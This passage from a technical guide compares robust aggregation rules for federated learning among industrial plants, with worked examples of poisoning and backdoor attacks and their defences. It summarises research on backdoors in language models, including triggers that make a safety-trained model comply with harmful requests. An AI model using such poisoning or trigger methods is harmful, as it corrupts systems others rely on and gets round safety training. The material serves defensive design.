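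A smaller number of false windows also does harm. Adding 400 raises the threshold to the 99.9th percentile of the honest data, leaving only about 100 honest windows above it. Every plant then misses faults whose errors fall between the old and new thresholds.

If each site instead computes its own threshold and the server averages the ten, the result for means applies. If nine honest sites each report a threshold of 2 and the compromised site reports 92, the average is 11.

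### When false data can do the work of a false update

These examples involve simple calculations. Whether an intruder can get the same control over a larger model through data alone depends on the conditions behind the equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues. It applies to personalised systems in which a penalty in the training formula keeps each user's model close to a shared one, and it requires the following:

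- The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is convex. Roughly, it has one valley and no separate dips where training can get stuck.
- The server uses a constant step size, and the false updates settle towards a fixed value.
- Training recovers a user's own model closely if that user supplies enough records, whatever the other users supply.

If the false updates converge, an honest site with a certain fixed personal model would send nearly the same update. The intruder fabricates records to fit that model.

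Linear regression and logistic regression (a simple classification method) meet the condition on recovering a user's model, so a plain soft sensor or fault classifier may be open to this kind of imitation. Deep networks generally fail the condition because two networks can compute the same function with different parameters, which leaves no single set for training to recover.

One exception is a network whose layers are all fixed except the last. The theory then essentially applies to that last layer, which some plants would train when they adapt a time-series foundation model. The intruder would also have to construct readings that the fixed layers turn into chosen internal values. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that generative networks can do this in some applications, but the results might not pass for real process data.

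The theorem guarantees that suitable false data exist, but not that a site could supply enough of them. Capping each site's records can therefore break the third condition in practice. The form of the penalty also affects whether an attack succeeds. In a test on handwritten digits, one malicious user trained alongside ten honest users, who had 6,000 images each, and sent false updates to make the shared model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded when the penalty was the squared distance between the personal and shared models. It failed when the penalty was the plain distance, which limits every user's pull on the shared model to the same maximum, much as clipping does.

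Checking that a site followed the agreed training procedure would not expose poisoned data. The site could hand over its complete dataset and prove that it did every calculation correctly, so an auditor would have to find the fault in the records themselves.

### Whether more plants dilute an attack

Under a plain mean, one compromised site can move the model as far among a hundred plants as among ten, because the intruder can multiply its update by a hundred instead of ten. Clipping with equal weights makes the site's influence shrink as plants are added. With a limit of 1.5, one site can shift the mean by at most 0.3 among ten plants and 0.03 among a hundred. The shared threshold falls between these two cases. An intruder who needs 5 per cent of one site's windows to control the threshold among ten equal plants needs half of them among a hundred, and loses full control only at 200 plants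 or more.

There is strong evidence against relying on dilution to prevent backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

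One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

The result also held when the researchers trained a finished model further on a smaller dataset, which is closer to how a vendor might adapt a general model to plant data. They taught an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

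If sensor models behaved in the same way, adding plants would not make the attack much harder, and each new plant would give attackers another place to break in. If 250 false windows were enough and each plant supplied 10,000 windows, the false ones would make up 0.25 per cent of the data from ten plants and 0.025 per cent of the data from a hundred. In both cases they would make up 2.5 per cent of the compromised site's data.

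The averaging argument and the experiment are compatible. Averaging protects a parameter when training on honest data moves it back, and adding more plants strengthens that correction. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model has learned about that phrase. This explanation is an inference, but it fits two earlier findings. Sun and colleagues argued that honest clients can correct a backdoor if they hold correctly labelled examples of the same inputs. In the image tests of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a backdoor triggered by green cars faded sooner than one triggered by a striped wall, perhaps because green cars were more similar to the honest participants' images.

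There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 250 to plants. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and it isn't clear how many sensor windows that equals. A rare phrase also stands out from ordinary text more than a pattern stands out from noisy measurements, because honest readings may resemble the pattern by chance and carry the correct label. The smallest language model has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the engine model of Mitra and colleagues, and a small network may have less room for a backdoor alongside its normal task. The tests by Mitra and colleagues also compared only four and six clients.

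Centralized training also differs from federated learning, where averaging in each round cancels much of a backdoor that the attacker hasn't scaled up. Souly and colleagues studied only a few narrow backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened its effect. They did not assess whether backdoors from initial training would survive the later training stages of a commercial language model.

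This question is still open for sensor data. A vendor could test it fairly easily by adding clean plants while keeping the number of false windows fixed. Until then, a designer can count on extra plants to protect what their honest records cover, such as a common fault or a well-measured slope. For a rare pattern that only the compromised site supplied, it is safer to assume that a hundred plants offer no more protection than ten.

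## Choose a rule for combining the plants' updates

A limit on update size weakens a false update, but the server still adds it to the mean. Robust aggregation rules go further and reduce or ignore the influence of updates that disagree with the others. To compare the main rules, suppose ten plants send these changes to one parameter:

−19, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2

The −19 comes from a compromised plant. The nine honest values average 1.0, so the mean of all ten is again −1.0, and clipping at 1.5 again gives 0.75.

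In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of clients, $\delta_i$ is the update from client $i$, and $f$ is the number of compromised clients the server's operator wants to withstand. None of these formulas uses the sample counts clients declare, so a client gains nothing by overstating its count.

### Median and trimmed mean

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the $n$ values it receives for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two when $n$ is even. Here both middle values are 1.0, so the median is 1.0. If fewer than half the clients are compromised, the median lies within the range of the honest clients' values.

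The trimmed mean also works on one parameter at a time. The server drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k}\delta_{(i)} ,$$

where $\delta_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th value in sorted order and $k$ must be at least $f$. With $k = 1$ the server drops −19 and 1.2, and the other eight values average 7.8/8 = 0.975. If the intruder replaces −19 with any other number, the result stays between 0.975 and 1.025. No attack by one plant, however clever, can do more than that to this parameter in one round.

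Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy these rules give up. They assumed that all clients draw their records from the same distribution. If each client has $N$ records and a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} .$$

The first term is the error added by the attack, and the second is the ordinary sampling error that remains without one. For problems with a single sharply defined best model, no rule can achieve a better order of error. The median adds a term of order $1/N$, but it makes milder assumptions about the data and needs no estimate of the number of attackers. If one plant in ten is malicious, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the first term is about a third of the second. This suggests that one compromised plant adds less error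 than the limited amount of data does, although the formula leaves out constant factors.

It also leaves out the number of parameters, which matters a great deal for a small federation. The median theorem of Yin and colleagues applies only when the number of clients is more than several times the number of parameters, which means more than 100,000 clients for the 30,018-parameter engine model of Mitra and colleagues. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, under weaker assumptions about the data, the error of both rules can exceed the best possible by a factor equal to the square root of the number of parameters, or about 170 for the engine model. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust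 Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both rules as simple, fast and still good when there are few parameters, which fits a linear soft sensor better than a deep network.

In practice both rules work better than these bounds suggest. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 clients, two of which had reversed their labels so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on. With the plain mean, accuracy was 88.0 per cent without the attack and 76.8 per cent with it. Under the same attack, the median gave 87.2 per cent and the trimmed mean 86.9 per cent.

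### Geometric median, Krum and Bulyan

Treating parameters separately can produce a combined update that resembles none of the originals. If three plants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each parameter is 0, and the model learns nothing from any of them. The geometric median avoids this by treating each update as a point in space and finding the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

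$$\arg\min_{v}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \delta_i - v\rVert .$$

For the three plants, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). An update a thousand units away pulls the result no harder than one two units away, because only its direction matters. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the ten-plant example again gives 1.0. The server has to approximate the geometric median in several passes, but Karimireddy and colleagues used only three in their tests.

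Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's update and discards the rest. An obvious way to choose would be to take the update closest to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat that. One sends an extreme value that drags the centre of the group away from the honest updates, and the other sends that false centre. Krum therefore ignores the most distant updates when it scores each client:

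$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\lVert \delta_i-\delta_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\delta_i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score.

With ten plants and $f = 1$, each score covers seven neighbours. For an update of 1.0, these are the two other 1.0s, the two 0.9s, the two 1.1s, and either 0.8 or 1.2. The squared distances add up to 0 + 4 × 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.08.

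| Update | Plants that sent it | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| −19 | 1 | 2,788.07 |

Krum returns 1.0. It requires $n > 2f + 2$, which means at least five clients to withstand one attacker. The number of distances to calculate grows with the square of the number of clients, which is a serious burden with thousands of phones, but ten plants need only 45. The bigger drawback for plants is that Krum discards nine of the ten updates in that round. Multi-Krum discards fewer by averaging several of the lowest-scoring updates. The seven lowest-scoring updates here are the 0.9s, 1.0s and 1.1s, which also average 1.0.

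Krum and Multi-Krum measure distance over all parameters together, so a large change to one parameter among thousands may hardly affect the score. Bulyan adds a second step to deal with this:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the winning update into a selected set and scoring those that remain.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the ones closest to that median.

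Published descriptions of Bulyan differ slightly on how many updates to keep. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the server selects $n-2f-2$ updates and averages $n-4f-2$ values for each parameter, while *FedGraM* (2025) gives $n-2f$ and $n-4f$. The first version selects six of the ten plants and averages four values, which gives 0.975 or 1.025 depending on how the server breaks ties. Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ plants, or seven for one attacker. With seven plants, the first version uses a single value for each parameter instead of an average.

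All these rules have a drawback even when every plant is honest, because they favour updates near the middle of the group. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this with a set of handwritten digits in which half the examples were of one digit, a quarter of the next, and so on. They spread the data evenly over 16 clients, none of them attackers, and each client used one example at a time. Under the geometric median, Krum and the coordinate-wise median, the model learned only the two most common digits and reached about 75 per cent accuracy, which was those digits' share of the data. The trimmed mean did not have this problem. Larger batches reduce the effect. Failures are rare in plant data, so a vendor using one of these rules should check whether the trained model still recognises the rare faults.

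### Centred clipping and trusted reference data

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centred clipping as an alternative that keeps the contribution of unusual but honest updates. The server starts from a reference $v$, usually the combined update from the previous round, and limits how far each new update can pull away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\delta_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

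If $v$ is 1.0 and the limit $\tau$ is 0.5, the honest deviations pass unchanged and cancel out. The intruder's deviation of −20 shrinks to −0.5, and the result is 1.0 − 0.5/10 = 0.95. Ordinary clipping measures each update from zero, so its limit must be large enough for a whole honest update. Centred clipping can use a tighter limit because it only has to allow for the differences between updates. In the digit test above, the imbalance did not affect centred clipping.

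*FLTrust* takes its reference from data that the server's operator has collected and checked. In each round:

1. The server trains the current shared model on this small reference set, which gives a reference update $\delta_0$.
2. It computes the cosine $c_i$ of the angle between each client's update and $\delta_0$. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle, and negative beyond that.
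3. It gives each client a trust score equal to $c_i$, or 0 if $c_i$ is negative.
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of $\delta_0$.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0,c_j)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,c_i)\,\frac{\lVert\delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert}\,\delta_i .$$

Suppose the reference update in the example is +1. The −19 points the other way, so it scores 0. The other nine all become +1, and the result is 1.0. If the reference update were +0.7, the result would be 0.7, because the server rescales the clients' updates to a length they can't affect.

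An intruder can still push the model sideways, at right angles to the reference update. If nine honest plants' updates match the reference exactly and the intruder's lies at 45 degrees to it, the intruder's update scores 0.71 and shifts the result sideways by 0.71 × 0.71/9.71, or about 5 per cent of the reference update's length. No other angle produces a noticeably larger shift. But if the honest plants score only 0.3 each, the same update shifts the result by about 15 per cent, so a reference set that represents the plants poorly gives the intruder more influence.

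*FLTrust* reports tests on six datasets, five of images and one of human activity recorded with smartphones. With fewer than 100 reference examples, the rule withstood all the attacks tried. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, accept that requiring trusted data at the server helps against poisoning but argue that it breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server stores no client data. This objection is weaker for plants, because a vendor can record reference data on its own test rig without asking any customer for records. A greater difficulty is that an intruder who corrupts the reference set can make honest plants lose their influence.

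### What the guarantees cover

The mathematical guarantees promise either that one round's combined update stays near the honest average, or that repeated rounds approach a model with low error on honest data. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, in a direction that reduces the error, provided that

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g\rVert , \qquad \eta^2 = 2h + \frac{2f\,\big(h-2+f(h-1)\big)}{h-f-2} .$$

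Here $h = n-f$ is the number of honest clients, $g$ is the true update (the one perfect information would give), $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical length of the random error in an honest update. For ten plants and one attacker, $\eta$ is 4.8, so the random error must be less than about a fifth of the true update. For twenty plants and still one attacker, $\eta$ rises to 6.5, which makes the condition stricter. Early in training, when updates are large, a plant may satisfy the condition by using plenty of data in each step. Near the end of training, the true update shrinks towards zero, so the guarantee lapses when the model is most exposed to a backdoor.

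Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that no rule can guarantee a squared error below $\alpha\rho^2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of malicious clients and $\rho^2$ is the average squared distance between two honest updates. Once attackers are in the majority, no rule can limit the error. With one compromised plant in ten, the unavoidable error is about a third of $\rho$. Their guarantee for centred clipping is much weaker. It holds only when at most 10 per cent of clients are malicious, and at that share its constant of 4,000 allows an error of about 20 times $\rho$. They did not try to improve the constant, and their tests suggest that the rule does far better.

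The theorem in *FLTrust* holds for any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the reference set comes from the same distribution as the plants' data and that the error has a single sharp minimum. Its bound grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to reference examples. For the engine model with 100 examples, that ratio is about 300, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

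None of these theorems rules out a backdoor. They only concern error on honest records, and a deep network can have low error on those while containing a fault that the trigger activates. For a simple model with one best set of parameters, a bound on the distance from that set limits the size of any hidden fault, but deep networks have no single best set.

### Small shifts inside the honest spread

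*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far an attacker can shift many parameters in a chosen direction while staying within the random variation between honest updates.

Krum is especially vulnerable. Suppose each honest update equals the true update plus an independent random error of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$, because both contain errors. If an attacker sends the honest average shifted by $z$ standard deviations in every parameter, the squared distance from that false update to each honest one is about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$. When $z$ is less than 1, the false update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so Krum selects it.

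A single attacker can do this if they can estimate the average of the honest updates. In tests by Baruch and colleagues, the attacker made that estimate from several compromised clients, but the researchers note that only one of those clients has to send the false update to Krum. An attacker with only one compromised client can make a rougher estimate from earlier rounds.

The trimmed mean and median resist one attacker much better. Baruch and colleagues calculate how far an attacker can shift the result by taking control of the median, which takes enough false values to form a majority together with the most extreme honest values. If attackers control 24 of 50 clients, they can shift it by 1.75 standard deviations. For ten plants, the formula gives about 0.8 standard deviations with four attackers, 0.25 with two, and zero with one.

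All the rules lost accuracy when there were many attackers. Baruch and colleagues trained an image classifier on 51 clients, about 20 per cent of which were malicious and shifted every parameter in their updates by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28 per cent under the plain mean, 45 per cent under the trimmed mean, 52 per cent under Bulyan and 66 per cent under Krum. The plain mean lost the least because it averaged the small false updates with all the honest ones, though a single large false update would have defeated it.

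The same approach also planted backdoors. With 12 of the 51 clients malicious, a digit classifier gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.9 per cent of triggered images under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Its ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Under the plain mean, the attack worked on 36.9 per cent of triggered images, but a stronger version raised this to 100 per cent. A rule that stops crude updates therefore may not stop a patient attacker who controls about a quarter of the clients.

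### Pushes that stay consistent over rounds

A single attacker can still exploit the small influence that a trimmed mean leaves. Suppose the shared model has reached its best value for a parameter, so the nine honest updates in the example centre on 0 instead of 1. The intruder can then shift the trimmed mean by 0.025 a round. If honest data do not constrain the parameter, it drifts by 1.25 in 50 rounds, compared with 7.5 under clipping alone. PoisonedFL (2025) is an attack that keeps its false updates consistent from round to round. It relies on fake clients, as Mouri and colleagues describe, so a federation that admits members by contract blocks that version, but an intruder at a real plant can also send consistent false updates.

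The main reply is worker momentum, the running average that each client sends in place of its latest update:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,\delta_{i,t} + \beta\,m_{i,t-1} .$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ this averages over roughly the last ten rounds. Random errors partly cancel, which cuts their variance to about a tenth and their standard deviation to about a third. A steady malicious push does not cancel, so a push that equaled one standard deviation of the honest updates now equals about three, and a robust rule can reject it more easily. In the trimmed-mean example, the largest shift the intruder can cause falls from 0.025 to about 0.008 a round.

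Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on an image classifier with 25 clients, of which five were malicious in most tests and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved all five robust rules, and centred clipping gave the best results in almost every case. They also proved that momentum works with any rule that keeps the error of a single round within a suitable bound. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the same clients throughout, which suits a federation with a fixed list of plants. If the server has access to individual updates, it can calculate the running averages itself instead of relying on the clients' software.

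Lasting differences between plants do not cancel over time, so momentum cannot remove them. Attackers have also adapted to momentum. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that pushes at an angle to the honest clients' momentum, because a defence would detect a push directly against it.

### Attacks fitted to the rule, and attackers who do not coordinate

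An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can search for the false update that does the most damage under it. *FLTrust* describes a general method by Fang and colleagues (2020), which looks for updates that push the combined result as far as possible in the opposite direction to the one it would take without the attack. A version tailored to the Krum rule raised a digit classifier's error rate from 10 to 90 per cent.

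The method works with one attacker or several, but how much one attacker can gain depends on the rule. Under Krum, a single false update may replace everyone else's. Under a trimmed mean, it cannot move the result outside the example's limits of 0.975 and 1.025. Keeping the rule secret is a poor defence, because Baruch and colleagues used the same false updates against all three robust rules they tested.

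The best-supported defence uses trusted reference data. *FLTrust* reports a test against an attack tailored to its own rule. When 60 per cent of the clients colluded in the attack, the digit classifier's error rate was 4 per cent, the same as with the plain mean and no attack. The same team designed both the defence and the attack, so independent attackers might do better.

Many published attacks assume that the malicious clients share information and send matching updates. Mouri and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't require this coordination or knowledge of the aggregation rule. Each compromised client adds a preset disturbance to its honest update and chooses the disturbance's size by watching how the shared model changes from round to round. They report that the attack got past eight defences on six datasets.

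They say malware could carry the attack to many clients at once, and they cite the usual estimate that a successful attack needs about 20 per cent of all clients. That would be one plant in a federation of five or two in a federation of ten. Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks between organisations unrealistic because breaking into several well-guarded networks is hard. However, a single malicious software update could reach several plants that run the same vendor's gateway software. Monitoring traffic between plants would not reveal the attackers, because they do not communicate. Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted reference set helps here too.

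Yue and colleagues compared many attacks and defences and found that every defence had its own weak point. They proposed letting the server choose among several rules as conditions change, and then built an attack that did 5 to 15 per cent more damage than earlier ones. Switching between rules makes the worst case less likely, but in a small federation it may be hard to tell whether a switch was justified.

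### Backdoors in a few layers

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning only a few important layers of the network. Mitra and colleagues cite work by Foroughi and colleagues (2026) in which such a backdoor succeeded in up to 97 per cent of cases while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The attack got past Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and another defence, FLAME.

The earlier distance calculation shows why this works against Krum. Suppose an attacker matches the honest average in most of the engine model's 30,018 parameters and changes only 300 of them. The attacker can shift each of those 300 by up to about ten standard deviations before the false update is as far from the honest updates as they are from each other. A single attacker can do this with a good estimate of the honest average. Mitra and colleagues found Krum effective against their own backdoor but warn that it would probably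 fail against this method.

Comparing updates layer by layer should make an attacker's change easier to detect, because the altered parameters would make up a larger share of their layer than of the whole update. Bulyan's second step and the trimmed mean check each parameter separately, so a single attacker cannot use a very large change in any of them. Several attackers, or one who makes small changes over many rounds, may still succeed, so the server's operator needs to test the finished model for backdoors whatever the aggregation rule.

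### Choosing for five to twenty plants

For most federations of this size, a reasonable starting point is to clip the updates, apply a trimmed mean, and use momentum. For each parameter, a trimmed mean uses most plants' updates and keeps one attacker's influence within the range of the honest values. Baruch and colleagues also preferred a variant of it among the existing defences. If the vendor has trustworthy, representative reference data, *FLTrust* offers protection even without an honest majority of plants.

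Any rule has little margin for error in a very small federation. With $f = 1$, Krum needs more than four clients, and with only four it compares each update with just one neighbour. Two attackers who sent identical updates would score zero, and Krum would select their update. In tests by Mitra and colleagues, Krum withstood two colluding operators out of four, while the median and trimmed mean failed, but this must have depended on how the attackers built their updates.

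The table's results come from the ten-plant example. The minimum is the fewest clients each rule needs to withstand an attack, given separately for one attacker and for two. For centred clipping, it is the fewest clients the proof covers.

| Rule | Result | Minimum for one; two | Main weakness | Suitability for five to twenty plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 0.75 | No fixed minimum | Steady pushes continue every round | Use with another rule |
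| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 3; 5 | Can ignore rare faults | Good for small models, or when the number of attackers is unknown |
| Trimmed mean | 0.975 | 3; 5 | Several attackers making small shifts | Best general choice, with momentum |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 3; 5 | Can ignore rare faults; steady pushes | Usable if tests show that it learns rare faults |
| Krum | 1.0 | 5; 7 | One well-made false update can win | Poor as the only rule |
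| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | 5; 7 | Changes confined to a few layers | Better than Krum, but needs a check on each layer |
| Bulyan | 0.975 or 1.025 | 7; 11 | Discards much honest data; small shifts | Worth testing from about eleven plants |
| Centred clipping | 0.95 | 10; 20 | Weak proven bound; needs a suitable limit | Good from ten plants, with momentum |
| FLTrust | 1.0 | No fixed minimum | Depends on clean, representative reference data | Strong if the vendor can supply and protect such data |

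## Check the rule against honest differences between plants

In the examples so far, the nine honest plants sent nearly identical updates. But real plants differ in equipment, feed and operating conditions. A robust rule uses only the updates, so it treats an unusual honest plant the same way as a corrupted one.

Suppose eight plants send these changes to one parameter:

0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2

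A ninth plant runs on a different feed and honestly sends 3.0. The mean of all nine is 1.22. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end removes 0.8 and 3.0 and returns 7.2/7 = 1.03, almost what the eight would have produced alone. The feed will still be different next round, so the rule will probably drop the ninth plant's value again. That plant then runs a model it has barely influenced, and the other eight gain nothing from its data on a feed they may have to use later.

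Suppose a tenth plant joins, and an intruder there also sends 3.0. The rule drops only one of the two high values, and the result rises to 10.2/8 = 1.275, more than any of the eight similar plants sent. That happens to be closer to the honest mean of 1.22, but a very low value from the intruder would make the rule drop the honest 3.0 and return 1.0. When the honest plants agreed, one attacker could move the trimmed mean only between 0.975 and 1.025. Here the range is 1.0 to 1.275, more than five times as wide, because the intruder decides whether the ninth plant's value counts. Dropping two values from each end would remove both 3.0s and give 1.05, but it would again exclude the ninth plant's honest value.

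*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured both effects on handwritten digits. In the first test, 20 honest clients held different digits, and some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, every digit was equally common, but five of the 25 clients were malicious and copied one honest client's update every round. No filter can remove these copies without also removing the honest original.

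| Rule | Accuracy with no attacker (%) | Accuracy when five clients copy an honest one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 |

In the first test, models trained with the three weakest rules learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches had fixed a similar problem when all clients held the same mix of digits, but they don't help here, because more data from one client doesn't make that client's data resemble the others'. When the clients' data were alike, copying did little harm, and accuracy stayed above 90 per cent with every rule.

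A vendor can run the first test before considering attacks. Using only records it trusts, the vendor trains one model with the plain mean and another with the chosen robust rule, then compares their errors for each plant and each fault. If one plant does much worse under the robust rule, the rule that protects the group is making the model less accurate for that plant, which may be better off training alone.

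### Limits that no rule can beat

Better rules can reduce this cost but not remove it. Let $\delta$ be the share of corrupted clients and $\zeta^2$ the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for any training method, there are cases in which

$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 \;\ge\; c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

for some constant $c$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the honest clients' average error at the final model. It would be zero at the best model. The proof uses clients whose error curves are smooth and have a single sharp minimum, so even these easy problems are subject to the limit. More rounds, more computing and momentum don't help, because $\zeta^2$ measures differences that last.

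Training can avoid this limit if one model can fit every plant. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero as training nears that model, so a false update stands out more. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that in this case training can reach the best model despite the attackers, as long as the plants' disagreement and the corrupted share are both small enough. Like the earlier guarantees, this one does not cover backdoors. If two plants differ because of their feed, and the model has no input that describes the feed, no single set of parameters suits both. Adding a measurement of feed composition may let one model serve both plants and reduce their disagreement.

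Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, refined the theory by splitting the differences into two parts. They assume that, for every setting of the model,

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i}\lVert\nabla f_i-\nabla f\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 ,$$

where the sum runs over the $h$ honest clients and $f_i$ is client $i$'s error. $G^2$ covers disagreement that remains at the best shared model. $B^2$ covers disagreement that grows as the model moves away from it.

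In the soft sensor that estimates impurity from temperature, plants with different true slopes still have different gradients at the best shared slope, which adds to $G^2$. Plants with the same true slope but different temperature ranges have gradients that all move the shared slope in the right direction, but by different amounts, which adds to $B^2$. If eight honest plants have the same spread of temperatures and a ninth has three times that spread, $B^2$ is about 1.8.

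The breakdown point is the share of corrupted clients beyond which an aggregation rule gives no guarantee. It is usually put at one half. Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} ,$$

where $f$ of the $n$ clients are corrupted. The one wide-ranging plant in the soft-sensor example therefore lowers the limit from a half to just over a quarter. Even below the limit, the extra error $\varepsilon$ can be at least

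$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ again measures how sharply error rises away from the best model. This theorem also assumes a smooth error curve with a single sharp minimum, and some disagreement at that minimum. With one corrupted plant in ten, the middle fraction becomes $1/(8-B^2)$.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Multiplier of $G^2/8\mu$ with one corrupted plant in ten |
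|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 7 | 11% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 10% | No guarantee |

The limit can fall below one half because not every plant has strong evidence about every parameter. Suppose that, of ten plants, three have data that strongly favour one value, three have data that strongly favour another, and the remaining four have data that slightly favour the second. The server's operator believes three plants are corrupted but doesn't know which. If the second group is corrupted, the best value for the honest plants is near the first group's, because the other four plants' data only slightly favour the second value. If the first group is corrupted, the second value is right. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it chooses will be wrong in at least one of them, and the error grows with the distance between the values.

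These are worst cases, and a particular federation may do better. Allouah and colleagues trained a linear regression with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three malicious ones. They used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean. Training succeeded under the four attacks they tried, although earlier theory offered no guarantee for such a problem.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

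Two methods make the updates more alike before the server applies its robust rule. In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, averages each group, and applies the rule to the averages.

Suppose six plants send +1 and four send −1, all honestly. The mean is 0.2, but the median is +1, the same as if the four had not taken part. Now suppose the server first averages the plants in random pairs, then takes the median of the five averages. A pair with one of each averages 0. In 95 per cent of shuffles, at least two pairs are mixed, which is enough to make the median 0, much closer to the mean.

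But one corrupted plant spoils its whole group. Groups of size $s$ cut the variance between honest inputs by a factor of $s$, but can raise the corrupted share by the same factor. If ten plants are grouped in pairs, one corrupted plant spoils one of the five pairs, and three corrupted plants could spoil three, a majority.

Karimireddy and colleagues found that pairs were usually enough. With no attacker, pairing raised the median's accuracy from 80.4 to 95.6 per cent and the geometric median's from 82.6 to 97.3. When five clients copied an honest one, pairing brought the geometric median back up to 91.2 per cent, but Krum only to 53.2. Centred clipping had little need of pairing in either test, and they recommend it for practical use. Its limit still has to suit the differences between the plants, and they describe setting it automatically as an open problem.

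Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, object that bucketing depends on luck, since an unfavourable shuffle can leave the server worse off. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance:

1. For each update, the server finds the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of those $n-f$.
3. It applies the robust rule to the $n$ averages.

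They compared the methods on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very different data at each client. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without an attack, the plain mean reached 98 per cent.

| Rule | Alone (%) | With bucketing (%) | With mixing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
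| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing was clearly better in this test, and bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst-case accuracy. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached during training. An operator without clean test data could not tell when training had reached that peak, so accuracy in service might be lower.

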